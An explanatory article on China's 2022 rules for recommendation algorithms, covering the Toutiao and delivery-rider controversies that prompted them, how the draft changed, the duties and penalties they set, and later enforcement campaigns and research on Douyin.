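# China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions of 2022

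## Why did China write rules for recommendation algorithms, and how did the draft change?

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) are a Chinese regulation on algorithms used in online services. Four government bodies signed them on 31 December 2021 and published them on 4 January 2022, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 2 covers algorithms that generate or synthesise content, push personalised items, rank and select, filter searches, and dispatch or make decisions. The Provisions therefore apply to a video app's feed, a travel site's prices and the software that sends a courier to a restaurant. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts the Provisions as one of China's first two significant AI regulations, although the term "artificial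 intelligence" does not appear in them.

The lead signatory, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is the country's internet regulator. It dates from 2014 and is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy, though it also holds a government title. It has always focused mainly on online content, and it later took on cybersecurity and data policy. The co-signatories were the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority. Under Article 3, the CAC handles overall coordination and the other three supervise within their own fields.

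The Provisions are a departmental rule, a type of regulation made by ministries or agencies that ranks below the legislature's laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. So where a law or State Council regulation has different terms, those terms apply instead, and most of the Provisions' own penalties apply only where no higher-ranking text sets one. A Chinese legal commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the Provisions as the third layer of algorithm regulation, on top of older sectoral laws such as the E-Commerce Law and data laws such as the Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021.

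### Toutiao and the missing editor

The rules began with a dispute over Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a news app launched in 2012 by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao chose stories for each reader based on their behaviour, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the algorithm's only purpose was to match people with what interested them, vulgar or not. He saw no reason for the company to teach its users values and rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year, Xi Jinping had demanded that official media serve the Party.

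The *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship newspaper, replied on 23 December. Without naming Toutiao, it argued in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. In another commentary, published on 6 July 2017 and translated by the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, Lu Hong complained that a reader who opened one article got a screenful of similar ones and had no way to refuse them. The off switch that the Provisions later required addresses that complaint directly. From 18 to 20 September 2017, the newspaper's website ran three attacks, one each day. One blamed vulgar content on the replacement of editors by algorithms. Another discussed the "information cocoon", the Chinese term for a feed that shows a user only more of the same. The last dealt with copyright and called on the government to improve its regulations.

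One possible reason for the fury at Toutiao, a news aggregator, is that it could keep state media out of people's feeds. Laskai, in *Arguing with Robots*, recalls a Chinese friend who liked this most about it. Sheehan's explanation is that the Party had no one to hold responsible for the stories Toutiao promoted. Since 1949 the Party had largely decided which stories got prominence, and even when private newspapers and websites appeared, it could find the person who had chosen to feature a story, but at Toutiao no person made that choice. This is an interpretation of motive, but it fits the repeated demand for an editor. There were also more ordinary complaints about misleading medical advertisements, copyright infringement and a lot of near-pornography. An employee of a different app told Sheehan that when monthly user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds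 and the numbers recovered.

After this criticism, the CAC's Beijing branch ordered Toutiao on 29 December 2017 to stop updating six channels for 24 hours, for spreading pornography and running a news service without a licence, according to Caixin Global's *Toutiao, Phoenix News Punished for Allegedly Spreading Porn* (2017). Toutiao promptly replaced its "Society" channel with "New Era", named after a slogan of Xi's. Radio Free Asia's *Two Chinese News Apps Suspended* quotes the Party tabloid *Global Times* describing the change as a way to promote "mainstream values". Article 6 of the Provisions uses a nearly identical phrase, "mainstream value orientation", for content in line with Party values.

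Heavier penalties followed in April 2018. On 9 April, app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and others removed four news apps on official orders, including Toutiao, which had more than 95 million daily users and was removed for three weeks. Caixin Global's *Four News Apps Removed Amid Tightening Content Crackdown* (2018) attributes the orders only to "regulators"; Sheehan names the CAC. On 10 April, the media regulator shut down Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance joke-sharing app with 17 million users, according to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018). At about four the next morning, Zhang published an apology, which the China Media Project translated. He wrote that his company had overrated technology and failed to see that socialist core values must lead it. Sixteen months earlier he had denied that he needed an editor, but he now promised to increase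 his content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and to strengthen the "editor-in-chief responsibility system".

Suspending one app does not address problems in others, and from 2019 the CAC moved towards general rules. It had an industry alliance set up a technical committee, which drafted a self-discipline pledge for platforms and, by 2020, a certification scheme for news recommendation systems. In December 2019 the CAC issued the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem. These divide content into classes to encourage, discourage or ban, and require recommendation systems to favour, resist or exclude items accordingly. They also require manual intervention in lists of hot topics and top searches. Much of this reappears in the 2022 text. The 2019 rules also mention a user's right to choose, but do not explain what it involves.

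A mandate came a year later, in December 2020, when the Party's Central Committee published an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" between 2020 and 2025. Its long list of tasks for internet law included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan reads this as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the obvious regulator for both.

### Riders and shoppers

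The content regulator's clause about couriers' pay has a separate origin from the Toutiao affair. It goes back to September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". About six million people delivered restaurant food in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held some 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders and set deadlines, which kept getting shorter as the two companies competed. Riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines for lateness. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that some of the recommended routes went straight through walls, and that one rider had his account deleted after he sought compensation for an injury.

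The article drew more than three million views on the social network Weibo within a month. A day after publication, Meituan responded by offering riders eight minutes of "flexible time." Ele.me offered customers a button to agree to wait five minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting the company's problem onto its users. In January 2021, an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over 5,000 yuan in unpaid wages.

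Timing helped the riders, because by late 2020 the government had turned against the large platforms, and criticism that might have been unwelcome a few years earlier now suited it. Police still detained riders who tried to lead strikes. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, issued guidance on food delivery. Platforms were to replace the "strictest algorithm" with a "moderate algorithm" that had looser time limits, and riders' income was not to fall below the minimum wage. The following month the CAC published its draft, which had its own clause on workers. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted the clause.

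Shoppers objected to algorithmic price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices based on their data, often with loyal customers paying more. CSIS translates the popular Chinese term for it as "big data swindling". In a survey that the Nandu Anti-Monopoly Research Team published in November 2020, 73 percent of respondents opposed the practice, which ranked second among their worries about platforms, behind the misuse of personal data. Earlier rules covered only some companies. The culture and tourism ministry prohibited the practice for online travel companies in August 2020, and antitrust guidelines of February 2021 dealt with firms that dominate their market. The Provisions extend the ban to any provider that uses recommendation algorithms to sell to consumers, but prohibit only "unreasonable" differences in treatment. Unlike the clause on workers, which can be traced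 to the *Renwu* article, this one did not come from a single scandal, but the CAC's official explanation of the Provisions names price discrimination among the abuses that made them urgent.

### How the CAC wrote the text

The CAC has long experience of controlling content but much less in-house knowledge of the engineering and law of algorithms, so it consults outside specialists. According to Sheehan, more than a hundred may advise on a single regulation. They come from universities, think tanks and the companies themselves, and while most only comment, the CAC asks some to write passages. One CAC bureau leads the drafting, and for the Provisions this was apparently the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public. After revision, it returns to the ministries. Agencies with a stake in the subject may sign the final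 version, and they can ask for a clause in return. Most of this happens out of public view, so outsiders have to infer who asked for what from the changes in the text.

The CAC published its draft on 27 August 2021, a week after the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law, and took comments until 26 September. On 17 September, the CAC and eight other departments issued a Guiding Opinion on Strengthening the Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms. It aimed to build a comprehensive system for governing algorithm security within about three years, and set out high-level principles rather than duties and fines like those in the draft. The CAC approved the final text on 16 November, according to the preamble to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), and the three co-signatories agreed to it before publication.

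### What changed between August and December

DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated both versions. The draft, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), has 30 articles and one issuer, the CAC. The final version, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), has 35 articles and four issuers. The table lists the main differences, with article numbers in brackets.

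| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| News | No separate clause | Licence required; no synthetic fake news (13) |
| Competition | No "self-preferencing" or improper competition (13) | No unreasonable restrictions on other providers, no monopolistic acts (15) |
| Older users | No clause | Services suited to their needs; action against fraud (19) |
| Discriminatory user tags | Banned (10) | No mention |
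| Users' control of tags | Choose, revise or delete (15) | Choose or delete (17) |
| Explanations | User may demand one, with a remedy (15) | Provider must give one and bear liability (17) |
| Clear ranking rules | Required (12) | Encouraged (12) |
| Dispatched workers | General duty to protect their rights (17) | Pay, rest and holidays named (20) |
| Logs | Keep for at least six months (23) | Keep "according to the law" (28) |
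| Fines | 5,000–30,000 yuan (27, 29) | 10,000–100,000 yuan (31, 33) |

The new news clause applies to all algorithmic services the licensing requirement that Toutiao was accused of breaching in 2017. It also bars platforms from distributing news from outlets outside a range set by the state. Graham Webster, who summarised the changes for DigiChina, traces the ban on fake news to a 2019 CAC rule on online audio and video. The drafters also strengthened content control in smaller ways. They moved "socialist core values" from last to second in Article 1's list of purposes, and added to Article 6 a duty to curb "harmful" as well as illegal information.

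The competition clause probably came from the market regulator, as Webster and Sheehan both suppose. The final text drops the term "self-preferencing", which means that a platform ranks its own products or services above those of rivals. Whether the broader Article 15 covers the practice depends on how antitrust law treats it. The draft itself set a fine for self-preferencing, whereas breaches of Article 15 are punished as other laws and rules provide.

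A user tag is a label, such as an interest, that a platform attaches to a user and uses to decide what to show them. The August draft forbade "discriminatory or biased" tags. The final Article 10 forbids only tags built from keywords for illegal or harmful information, which protects the information environment more than it protects the tagged user. The commentary that CSIS translated defends the cut by arguing that "discriminatory" and "biased" were too broad and elastic to apply, but concedes that the new wording is more lenient. The objection to vagueness has some merit, but the provisions also direct platforms to spread "positive energy", a term that is not much more precise.

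Under the draft, users who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights and interests could require the provider to explain itself and to improve or remedy the situation. The final text instead requires the provider to explain, and bear liability, "according to the law" where its algorithms have such an influence. Sheehan still lists the explanation among users' new rights, and it may work as one in effect, but users have lost the express power to demand it, and the provider's duty no longer depends on what the user believes. But the final version attaches its own fine to the whole article, where the draft did so only for the paragraph on tags, so a platform that offers no off switch now risks a fine under the Provisions themselves.

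The August draft already included protections for workers. Under its Article 17, platforms that dispatch workers were to improve the algorithms for allocating orders, calculating pay and setting hours, and to protect workers' rights and interests. Article 20 of the final version added specific rights to receive pay, to rest and to take holidays. Sheehan's 2024 paper lists the worker clause among the additions made after the draft and calls its arrival "mysterious", though it later correctly places worker protections in the draft.

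The remaining changes mostly eased the paperwork. Providers got ten working days instead of five to report a change in their filed information, and a reference to other law replaced the six-month minimum for keeping logs. But the minimum fine doubled, and the maximum more than tripled to 100,000 yuan. That is still far less than the $530 million antitrust fine Meituan received during the same crackdown.

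## What must platforms do, and what can users demand?

Article 2 applies the Provisions to companies of any size that use algorithmic recommendation to provide internet information services in mainland China. It lists five kinds of algorithm and ends with "and other such" technologies, which leaves regulators room to add others. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, gives everyday examples in *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a March 2022 article translated by CSIS. The question-and-answer site Zhihu pushes personalised items, the search engine Baidu filters results, and the marketplace Taobao ranks products.

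The definition covers all five kinds of algorithm only when they are used to "provide information to users". Delivery dispatch software qualifies because it sends couriers an order, a route and a deadline. Article 20 confirms this by setting duties for platforms that dispatch workers.

Article 2 limits the Provisions to services provided "within the mainland territory", in DigiChina's translation. The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2021), which the drafters could have used as a model, also binds companies abroad if they handle the data of people in China in order to sell to those people or analyse their behaviour. The Provisions have no such clause, so a feed that a Chinese company runs only for foreign users appears to fall outside them.

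### What platforms must promote and suppress

Article 6 requires platforms to uphold the mainstream value orientation and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to "vigorously present" content in line with mainstream values on front pages, hot-search lists, selected topics, rankings and pop-ups, and to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and user choice. Article 11 does not list the rest of a personalised feed, but the general duty in Article 6 still covers it.

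Platforms must also keep databases of features for recognising illegal and harmful content (Article 9). When they find illegal content, they must stop its spread at once, keep a record and report it to the authorities. They deal with harmful but legal content under the CAC's 2019 content rules. If they find unlabelled synthetic content, they must label it before it circulates further.

Article 8 bans algorithmic models that break the law or violate ethics, for instance by leading users into addiction or excessive spending. It gives no measure of addiction, such as hours of use, so companies have to guess where the limit lies. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, an explanation it published in March 2022, defends the reliance on ethics by arguing that technology is changing quickly while the law for it is still taking shape. Article 8 also requires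 companies to check their models, data and results regularly, but Xiong doubts that regulators can verify this. He argues that one illegal post is enough to show that content review has failed, while the effects of a recommendation algorithm only show up statistically, over a long period and across many users.

The measure aimed most directly at the information cocoon is voluntary. Article 12 encourages platforms to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. Lu Hong had complained about such repetition in the *People's Daily*. (DigiChina's English translation says "content de-weighting", but the Chinese term means removing duplicates.) Neither of the two articles on penalties for breaches of duty mentions Article 12.

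Under Article 14, platforms may not use algorithms to register fake accounts, trade accounts illegally or produce fake likes, comments and shares. They also may not block information, recommend content excessively, rig rankings or search results, or control hot-search lists to influence public opinion or evade supervision.

Article 14's restriction on controlling hot-search lists is hard to reconcile with Article 11, which orders platforms to intervene in those lists. The extent of the conflict depends on how Article 14 is read. In DigiChina's English translation, an "or" separates the interventions from "acts influencing online public opinion", so controlling a hot list would be illegal whatever the purpose, and Article 11 would require what Article 14 forbids. The Chinese text published by the Cyberspace Administration of China has only a comma there, and is more naturally read as barring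 platforms from intervening to sway opinion or escape supervision. Press reports of the agency's January 2022 announcement also suggest this reading, because they omit the list of interventions and give only the forbidden purposes.

Even on this narrower reading, some conflict remains, because filling a hot list with content that reflects Party values is also an attempt to influence public opinion. In practice, whether an intervention is allowed probably depends on whose interest it serves. An editor who moves a state-media story to the top of the list is complying with Article 11, while one who hides a story about the company's own misconduct is breaching Article 14. But neither article states this distinction, so a platform has to ask the regulator to find out whether a particular intervention is required or prohibited.

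### What users can demand

Article 16 requires platforms to tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation, and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner". Platforms do not have to disclose the code or the weight of each factor, so a general description can satisfy the requirement.

Article 17, the best-known part of the Provisions, requires platforms to offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. The platform chooses which to offer. An app with a non-personalised option can still rank items by, say, overall popularity, whereas a user who switches recommendation off is entitled to have the recommendation service stop immediately. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, an article mainly about copyright and the hidden demotion of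 posts, notes that a general recommendation algorithm still applies to users who opt out of the personalised one. Either way, the platform's Article 11 duties continue, and opting out does not remove the officially favoured items from the front page.

Read literally, the article requires only the off switch to be "convenient". It sets no standard for how easily users must be able to find a non-personalised option, or for the quality of what they see once personalisation is off. When Xiong turned off personalised recommendations on Zhihu, he counted no more than three new items a day on its "Select" page, and old answers kept coming back. He suspected that the company was making the alternative unattractive on purpose. To address hidden switches, he would follow European data protection law and require users' express permission before personalisation begins. The Provisions instead allow personalisation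 until the user objects.

Platforms must also let users choose or delete the user tags behind their recommendations. The CAC's March 2022 explanation presents this as a way to balance the interests of several parties. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the platform must provide an explanation and bear liability "according to the law". The final text of the Provisions dropped users' express right to demand that explanation, but Article 24 of the PIPL lets people require an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The PIPL right covers only decisions that use personal information, as most personalised ones do.

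Users complain first to the platform, which must provide a convenient channel and state how long it will take to reply (Article 22). Anyone can also report a breach to the authorities (Article 30). Friedmann argues that if a platform quietly reduces the traffic to someone's video, it would be logical to tell the uploader why, so that he or she can appeal. This goes beyond the text, since Article 16 requires platforms to give information only about how the system works in general, not about individual posts.

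Users can sue under the PIPL if a company rejects a request to exercise their rights under that law, but the Provisions themselves give them no right to sue. The PIPL also requires a company to compensate people harmed by its handling of personal data, unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

### Minors, older people, workers and consumers

Four articles add duties towards particular groups, including minors and older people. Platforms must develop modes suitable for minors. They may not push content that could lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or pick up bad habits, and they may not use recommendations to get them addicted (Article 18). Services for older people must take account of their needs in travel, medical care, shopping and everyday errands, and platforms must watch for fraud (Article 19).

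Article 20 protects dispatched workers' "lawful rights and interests", including pay and rest, and requires platforms to improve the algorithms for orders, pay, working time, and rewards and punishments. DigiChina's translation omits the punishments, which matters because fines for lateness were one reason riders ran red lights. The article sets no numerical standards, such as a maximum shift, a minimum delivery time, or a pay floor. Because it protects only "lawful" rights, how much it protects a particular worker depends on the rights that other rules already give them. The July 2021 guidance on food delivery was more specific about pay and included a minimum-wage floor.

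Article 21 covers algorithmic price discrimination. A platform may not use an algorithm to impose "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms based on consumers' preferences, trading habits or similar characteristics. This implies that some differences are reasonable, but the article does not define them. Higher fares for everyone at rush hour seem to fall outside the ban because they do not depend on who the customer is. A discount for new customers is harder to classify because it depends on the customer's history, and to a loyal customer it looks much like a surcharge.

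Later rules come closer to providing a test. In December 2025 the market regulator and the Cyberspace Administration of China issued measures on the rules of online trading platforms, in force since 1 February 2026. Article 31 bars platforms from using their service agreements and trading rules to set different prices for the same item under equal trading conditions without the consumer's knowledge. This replaces a judgement about reasonableness with questions of fact, though a platform could still argue that a customer's first order and fiftieth are not made under "equal trading conditions".

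Further rules on platform pricing took effect on 10 April 2026 and run for five years. They ban charging different prices for the same product under identical conditions, according to PolicyCN's *Beijing releases new rules to regulate internet platform pricing behaviour*. China Daily reports that they also promote transparency in dynamic and differentiated pricing, which suggests that some differentiated pricing is still legal. Regulators seem to object mainly to price differences that customers cannot see.

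### Which duties carry a fine

Article 31 of the Provisions sets penalties for violating one group of duties, while Article 32 refers violations of the rest to "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules" without naming a fine. DigiChina's translation of Article 31 lists Article 16 twice but omits no article. The Chinese original and Digital Policy Alert's translation list each article once.

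| Penalties in the Provisions themselves (Article 31) | Penalties left to other rules (Article 32) |
|---|---|
| Internal management systems and published rules (7) | Mainstream values; ban on spreading illegal content (6) |
| Regular checks; no addictive models (8) | Removing and reporting illegal content (9, second paragraph) |
| Content databases; labels on synthetic content (9, first paragraph) | Mainstream content on front pages and hot lists (11) |
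| User tags built on illegal or harmful keywords (10) | News licences and fake news (13) |
| Fake engagement and manipulated rankings (14) | Unfair restrictions on competitors (15) |
| Notice to users (16) | Minors and older people (18, 19) |
| Off switch, choice of tags, explanations (17) | Dispatched workers (20) |
| Complaint channels (22) | Price discrimination (21) |
| Filing with the algorithm registry (24, 26) | Security assessments and cooperation with inspectors (27; 28, second paragraph) |

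Under Article 31, regulators start with a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline. They fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the circumstances are serious, and they must then also order it to suspend information updates. For a large platform, the suspension could easily cost more than the fine. The February 2026 measures on trading platforms, also a departmental rule, use the same range for several offences, which suggests that the low maximum reflects the legal rank of such rules more than how seriously regulators take the conduct.

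For duties in the right-hand column, the penalty depends on which other rule applies, and it may be much harsher. Mondaq's *Revisions to cybersecurity law completed maximum penalty cap reaches RMB 10 million* reports company fines of up to 10 million yuan under the revised Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws on which the Provisions are based. But if no other rule punishes the act, Article 32 provides no penalty either. That limit also applies to the duties to promote mainstream values, protect couriers and charge fair prices, even though the disputes behind the Provisions were mostly about these duties.

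The PIPL matters most for users and shoppers, because its Article 24 bans unreasonable price differences and lets people opt out of personalised pushes and marketing. A company that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In grave cases the maximum is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue, and regulators can fine the responsible managers up to 1 million yuan each and bar them from senior posts for a time. Fifty million yuan is 500 times the ceiling in the Provisions. The CAC fined CNKI, an online platform, that amount in September 2023 for collecting too much personal information and related failings, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

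Penalties in higher-ranking laws take precedence over those in Article 31 of the Provisions. A platform that uses personal information to personalise its feed without offering a proper way to opt out should therefore face the PIPL's penalties first, with the fine in the Provisions as a fallback.

### An example: one app, three practices

Suppose a shopping and delivery app puts the off switch for its algorithmic recommendations five menus deep. It also charges a six-year customer 32 yuan for a lunch that a new customer gets for 26, and it gives couriers back-to-back deadlines that leave no time for a break in a twelve-hour shift.

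Hiding the switch breaches Article 17, which requires the off switch to be convenient. The company might reply that its button is a non-personalised option, which the article does not require to be convenient. A regulator could answer that an option few people can find has hardly been "provided", and could add a breach of Article 16 if the app also failed to tell users clearly about its algorithm. About three weeks after the Provisions took effect, Li (2022) wrote in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth* that most app operators had hidden the button deep in their settings. The PIPL's penalties apply first, and the Provisions' fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan applies only if the PIPL does not cover the case. Under both texts, regulators begin by ordering a correction, so a company that promptly moves the button to the top of the menu will probably pay no fine unless they consider the case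 grave.

Charging customers different prices for the same lunch falls under Article 21, which has no fine of its own. Article 32 allows penalties under the PIPL, up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of revenue in grave cases, and since February 2026 the measures on trading platforms have also allowed penalties under the Consumer Rights Protection Law. Much depends on why the prices differ. The app has a fair defence if it openly advertises six yuan off a first order, but a much weaker one if it raised the price because its data showed that this customer never compares prices. A customer is unlikely to sue over six yuan, but the PIPL allows prosecutors and certain consumer organisations to sue when a company infringes the rights of many people.

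Article 20 covers the couriers' deadlines and explicitly mentions rest and working time. Here too the Provisions set no fine, and Article 32 refers the regulator to other rules. The PIPL helps couriers less than it helps the shopper, because its ban on unfair treatment concerns trading conditions such as price. A courier might use the PIPL's right to an explanation by arguing that the app uses his personal data to make automated decisions about his work. But to punish the company for the schedule itself, the authorities would have to find a labour rule that covers this courier and that the schedule breaks.

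## How have the rules been enforced, and what has changed for users and workers?

Regulators have enforced the Provisions mainly through special campaigns. In these time-limited drives, regulators set targets, companies inspect and correct themselves, and officials check the results. Campaigns suit a rule whose largest fine is 100,000 yuan, because regulators gain more from a redesigned app than from a fine of that size. But campaigns leave little public record, because a company that corrects a fault during self-inspection may not appear in any penalty notice. Outsiders mostly learn what officials asked for and which new features the companies announced.

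### Two campaigns

The CAC opened its first algorithm campaign on 8 April 2022, less than six weeks after the Provisions took effect. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) gives the full text of the order, under which companies had until early December to compare their algorithms with the Provisions and correct what fell short. A joint group led by the CAC would inspect some companies on site, and local offices could inspect others. The inspectors concentrated on large platforms with strong public opinion properties or social mobilization capability, and were also to press companies to file their algorithms and spread more "positive energy".

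Official totals for 2022 combine this campaign with other enforcement work, so they don't show what it achieved on its own. Qingdao Morning Post's *2023年“清朗”专项行动重点整治九大方面问题* (2023) reports the CAC's figures for all 13 "Clear" campaigns that year: more than 54 million illegal or harmful items deleted, 6.8 million accounts dealt with and over 7,300 websites closed. Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023) reports that, across all its law enforcement in 2022, the agency investigated 8,608 websites and platforms, warned 6,767 and fined 512, or about 6 percent of those investigated.

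The next algorithm campaign ran from 24 November 2024 to 14 February 2025 and involved all four agencies that had signed the Provisions. Caixin Global's *Tightening the Rulebook to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025) contrasts the campaign's aim of clearer rules and more transparent algorithms with the earlier crackdown on platforms' expansion and monopoly. The campaign targeted repetitive feeds and addiction, manipulated rankings, price discrimination, and harm to gig workers. Lim's *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (2024) gives unrealistic delivery timetables as an example of the harm to workers. Companies also had to improve services for children and older people. They had until 31 December to inspect themselves. Officials verified the results in January and were to finish assessing them by 14 February, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance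 governance over algorithm issues*.

The agencies attached a checklist, which Cai Ming, a lawyer at the firm Guantao, sets out in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Several entries turn vague or voluntary clauses of the Provisions into items an inspector can check.

| Subject | Provisions | Campaign checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Convenient; recommendation stops at once | The app must still work normally, without frequent pop-ups urging users to switch back |
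| User tags | Users may choose or delete them | Users may skip choosing interests; "not interested" must reduce similar items |
| Repetitive content | Platforms encouraged to remove duplicates and break up runs | Platforms must have such measures and record their results |
| Trending lists | Clear ranking rules encouraged | Ranking factors published with examples; logs of ranks and popularity scores |
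| Prices | No "unreasonable" differences | Same original price for every user; coupon terms shown; true reason given when a coupon claim fails |

The line on prices is the most useful, because "unreasonable" gave companies so little guidance. In Cai's reading, a shop may still give new customers a discount or send parents coupons for toddlers' products. The risk begins when a platform treats people within the same group differently according to their income or spending power. This is a lawyer's interpretation. A platform that gives everyone the same list price can still hand out very unequal coupons, so an inspector would have to examine how the coupons were allocated.

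The CAC announced results on 22 May 2025. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (Dou, 2025) describes mostly new features. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, had added a tool that lets users review what they have recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, had added a similar tool and an "Explore More" button, and Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had improved various functions. Dou mentions no fines and no measurement of whether feeds had become more varied. A CAC official conceded that some features worked poorly, that recommended content was often of low quality and that feeds still fell short of public expectations, and promised regular inspections.

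In August 2025 the internet regulator in Beijing ordered the large platforms under its supervision to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. The first batch included Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Article 16 had required nearly the same disclosures since March 2022, but the order put them in one place, a section of the regulator's WeChat account. The regulator probably would not have needed to issue the order if the platforms' earlier notices had been adequate.

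### Penalties and trending lists

In September 2025 the CAC again acted against Toutiao, the news app whose lack of an editor had started the dispute over algorithms, for showing unsuitable content on its main trending list and displaying related topics prominently on its landing page. The CAC had its Beijing branch summon the company, order it to correct the problem by a deadline, issue a warning and punish the individuals responsible. The official statement, in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully investigated and dealt with the case* (2025), mentions no fine. It names only the CAC's 2019 regulation on the online content ecosystem, but the words "such as" mean other rules may also have applied.

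This choice of rule makes sense because Article 11, which covers trending lists, has no penalty of its own. Neither the totals for 2022 nor the accounts of the later campaign identify a fine imposed under the Provisions. But counting only penalties that cite the Provisions would miss cases like Toutiao's, where officials enforced the same duty under a different rule.

Li's *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment* (2025) reports that the CAC also took action against Weibo and the video app Kuaishou that month because celebrity gossip and trivia had filled their trending lists. At a forum session organised by a CAC bureau on 30 March 2025, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, had said that 96 percent of the social and current-affairs topics on its hot-search list in 2024 came from "media". He also said that the number of topics hosted by media in the top ten rose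 by 90 percent in the second half of that year over the previous period. Guangming Online's *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025), which reports the speech, also describes Weibo's method, a scheme run with media organisations since 2024 that gets more "positive energy" topics onto the list and gives them extra traffic.

Wang did not specify official media. Since platforms may carry news only from outlets within a range set by the state, many of these outlets are probably state-run, but the 96 percent is not a measured share of Party or government sources. It also does not cover entertainment, where the gossip was. Without a figure from before 2022 for comparison, it cannot show how far the Provisions changed the list, though the scheme is what Article 11 calls for. The scheme is also in tension with the campaign's demand for diversity, since a list can cover many subjects and still take nearly all its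 current affairs from one kind of source.

### What users gained

Douyin disclosed more than most platforms, announcing ten transparency measures in January 2025 and opening a website on 30 March that explains its recommendations. TechNode, a technology news site, describes two of the models. In the "two-tower" model, one network turns data about a user into a string of numbers and another does the same for each video. The system then favours videos whose numbers are close to the user's. The "Wide&Deep" model combines a part that memorises which features occurred together in past data with a part that generalises to combinations that were rare or absent in that data.

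According to Securities Times' *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (2025), Douyin engineer Liu Chang said that the app hardly relies on labelling users or videos, and that its neural networks directly estimate how likely each user is to finish a video, like it or respond in some other way. If Liu is right, deleting a user tag on Douyin, as Article 17 allows, may change little, because the system stores what it has learned about the user as numbers that nobody can read as "likes football", though switching personalisation off would still work.

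On 8 January 2025, during the campaign, Douyin's vice-president Li Liang denied that its algorithm creates information cocoons. The company's president, Han Shangyou, later said that users shown only one kind of content soon get bored, so Douyin optimises for more than 100 goals at once and also responds to what people search for. This gives Douyin a commercial motive to avoid monotony, but a feed can be varied enough to keep someone watching while still leaving out most of what they would disagree with. Outsiders cannot check these claims, and Securities Times reports that the market regarded some platforms' disclosures as disguised publicity because they announced improvements without explaining the core rules or offering any third-party verification.

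Experiments give better evidence on the effects of going without personalisation, though not yet on the off switch itself. In 2022 a team including economists at Peking University randomly assigned Douyin users to three groups for four weeks. One group carried on as usual, another logged out of their accounts "so that the algorithm stops working", and the third gave up Douyin. The registered plan was for 75 people in each group (Gao, 2022, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*). *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, which appears to report the results, found that people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin significantly less afterwards. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and thought worse of the app. Those who had given up Douyin returned to their old habits, and, surprisingly, their mental health was worse. Neither group changed in cognitive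 ability or in how polarised their opinions were.

The result suggests that using a less interesting version of Douyin breaks the habit better than not using it at all. But logging out cuts users off from their own accounts as well as turning off personalisation, and that inconvenience may explain some of the fall in use. The experiment also had only about 75 people per group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions and does not settle whether personalisation narrows people's views.

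The team has since registered a larger study, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025), with 750 participants, 250 per group, planned for 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. Under the analysis plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), a program would check participants' online status eight times a day, and participants would send in weekly screenshots of their screen time. Those who followed their instructions would earn an extra 10 yuan a week. Participants would still log out instead of using the off switch, so the larger sample does not remove the first problem. The registry entry has no results.

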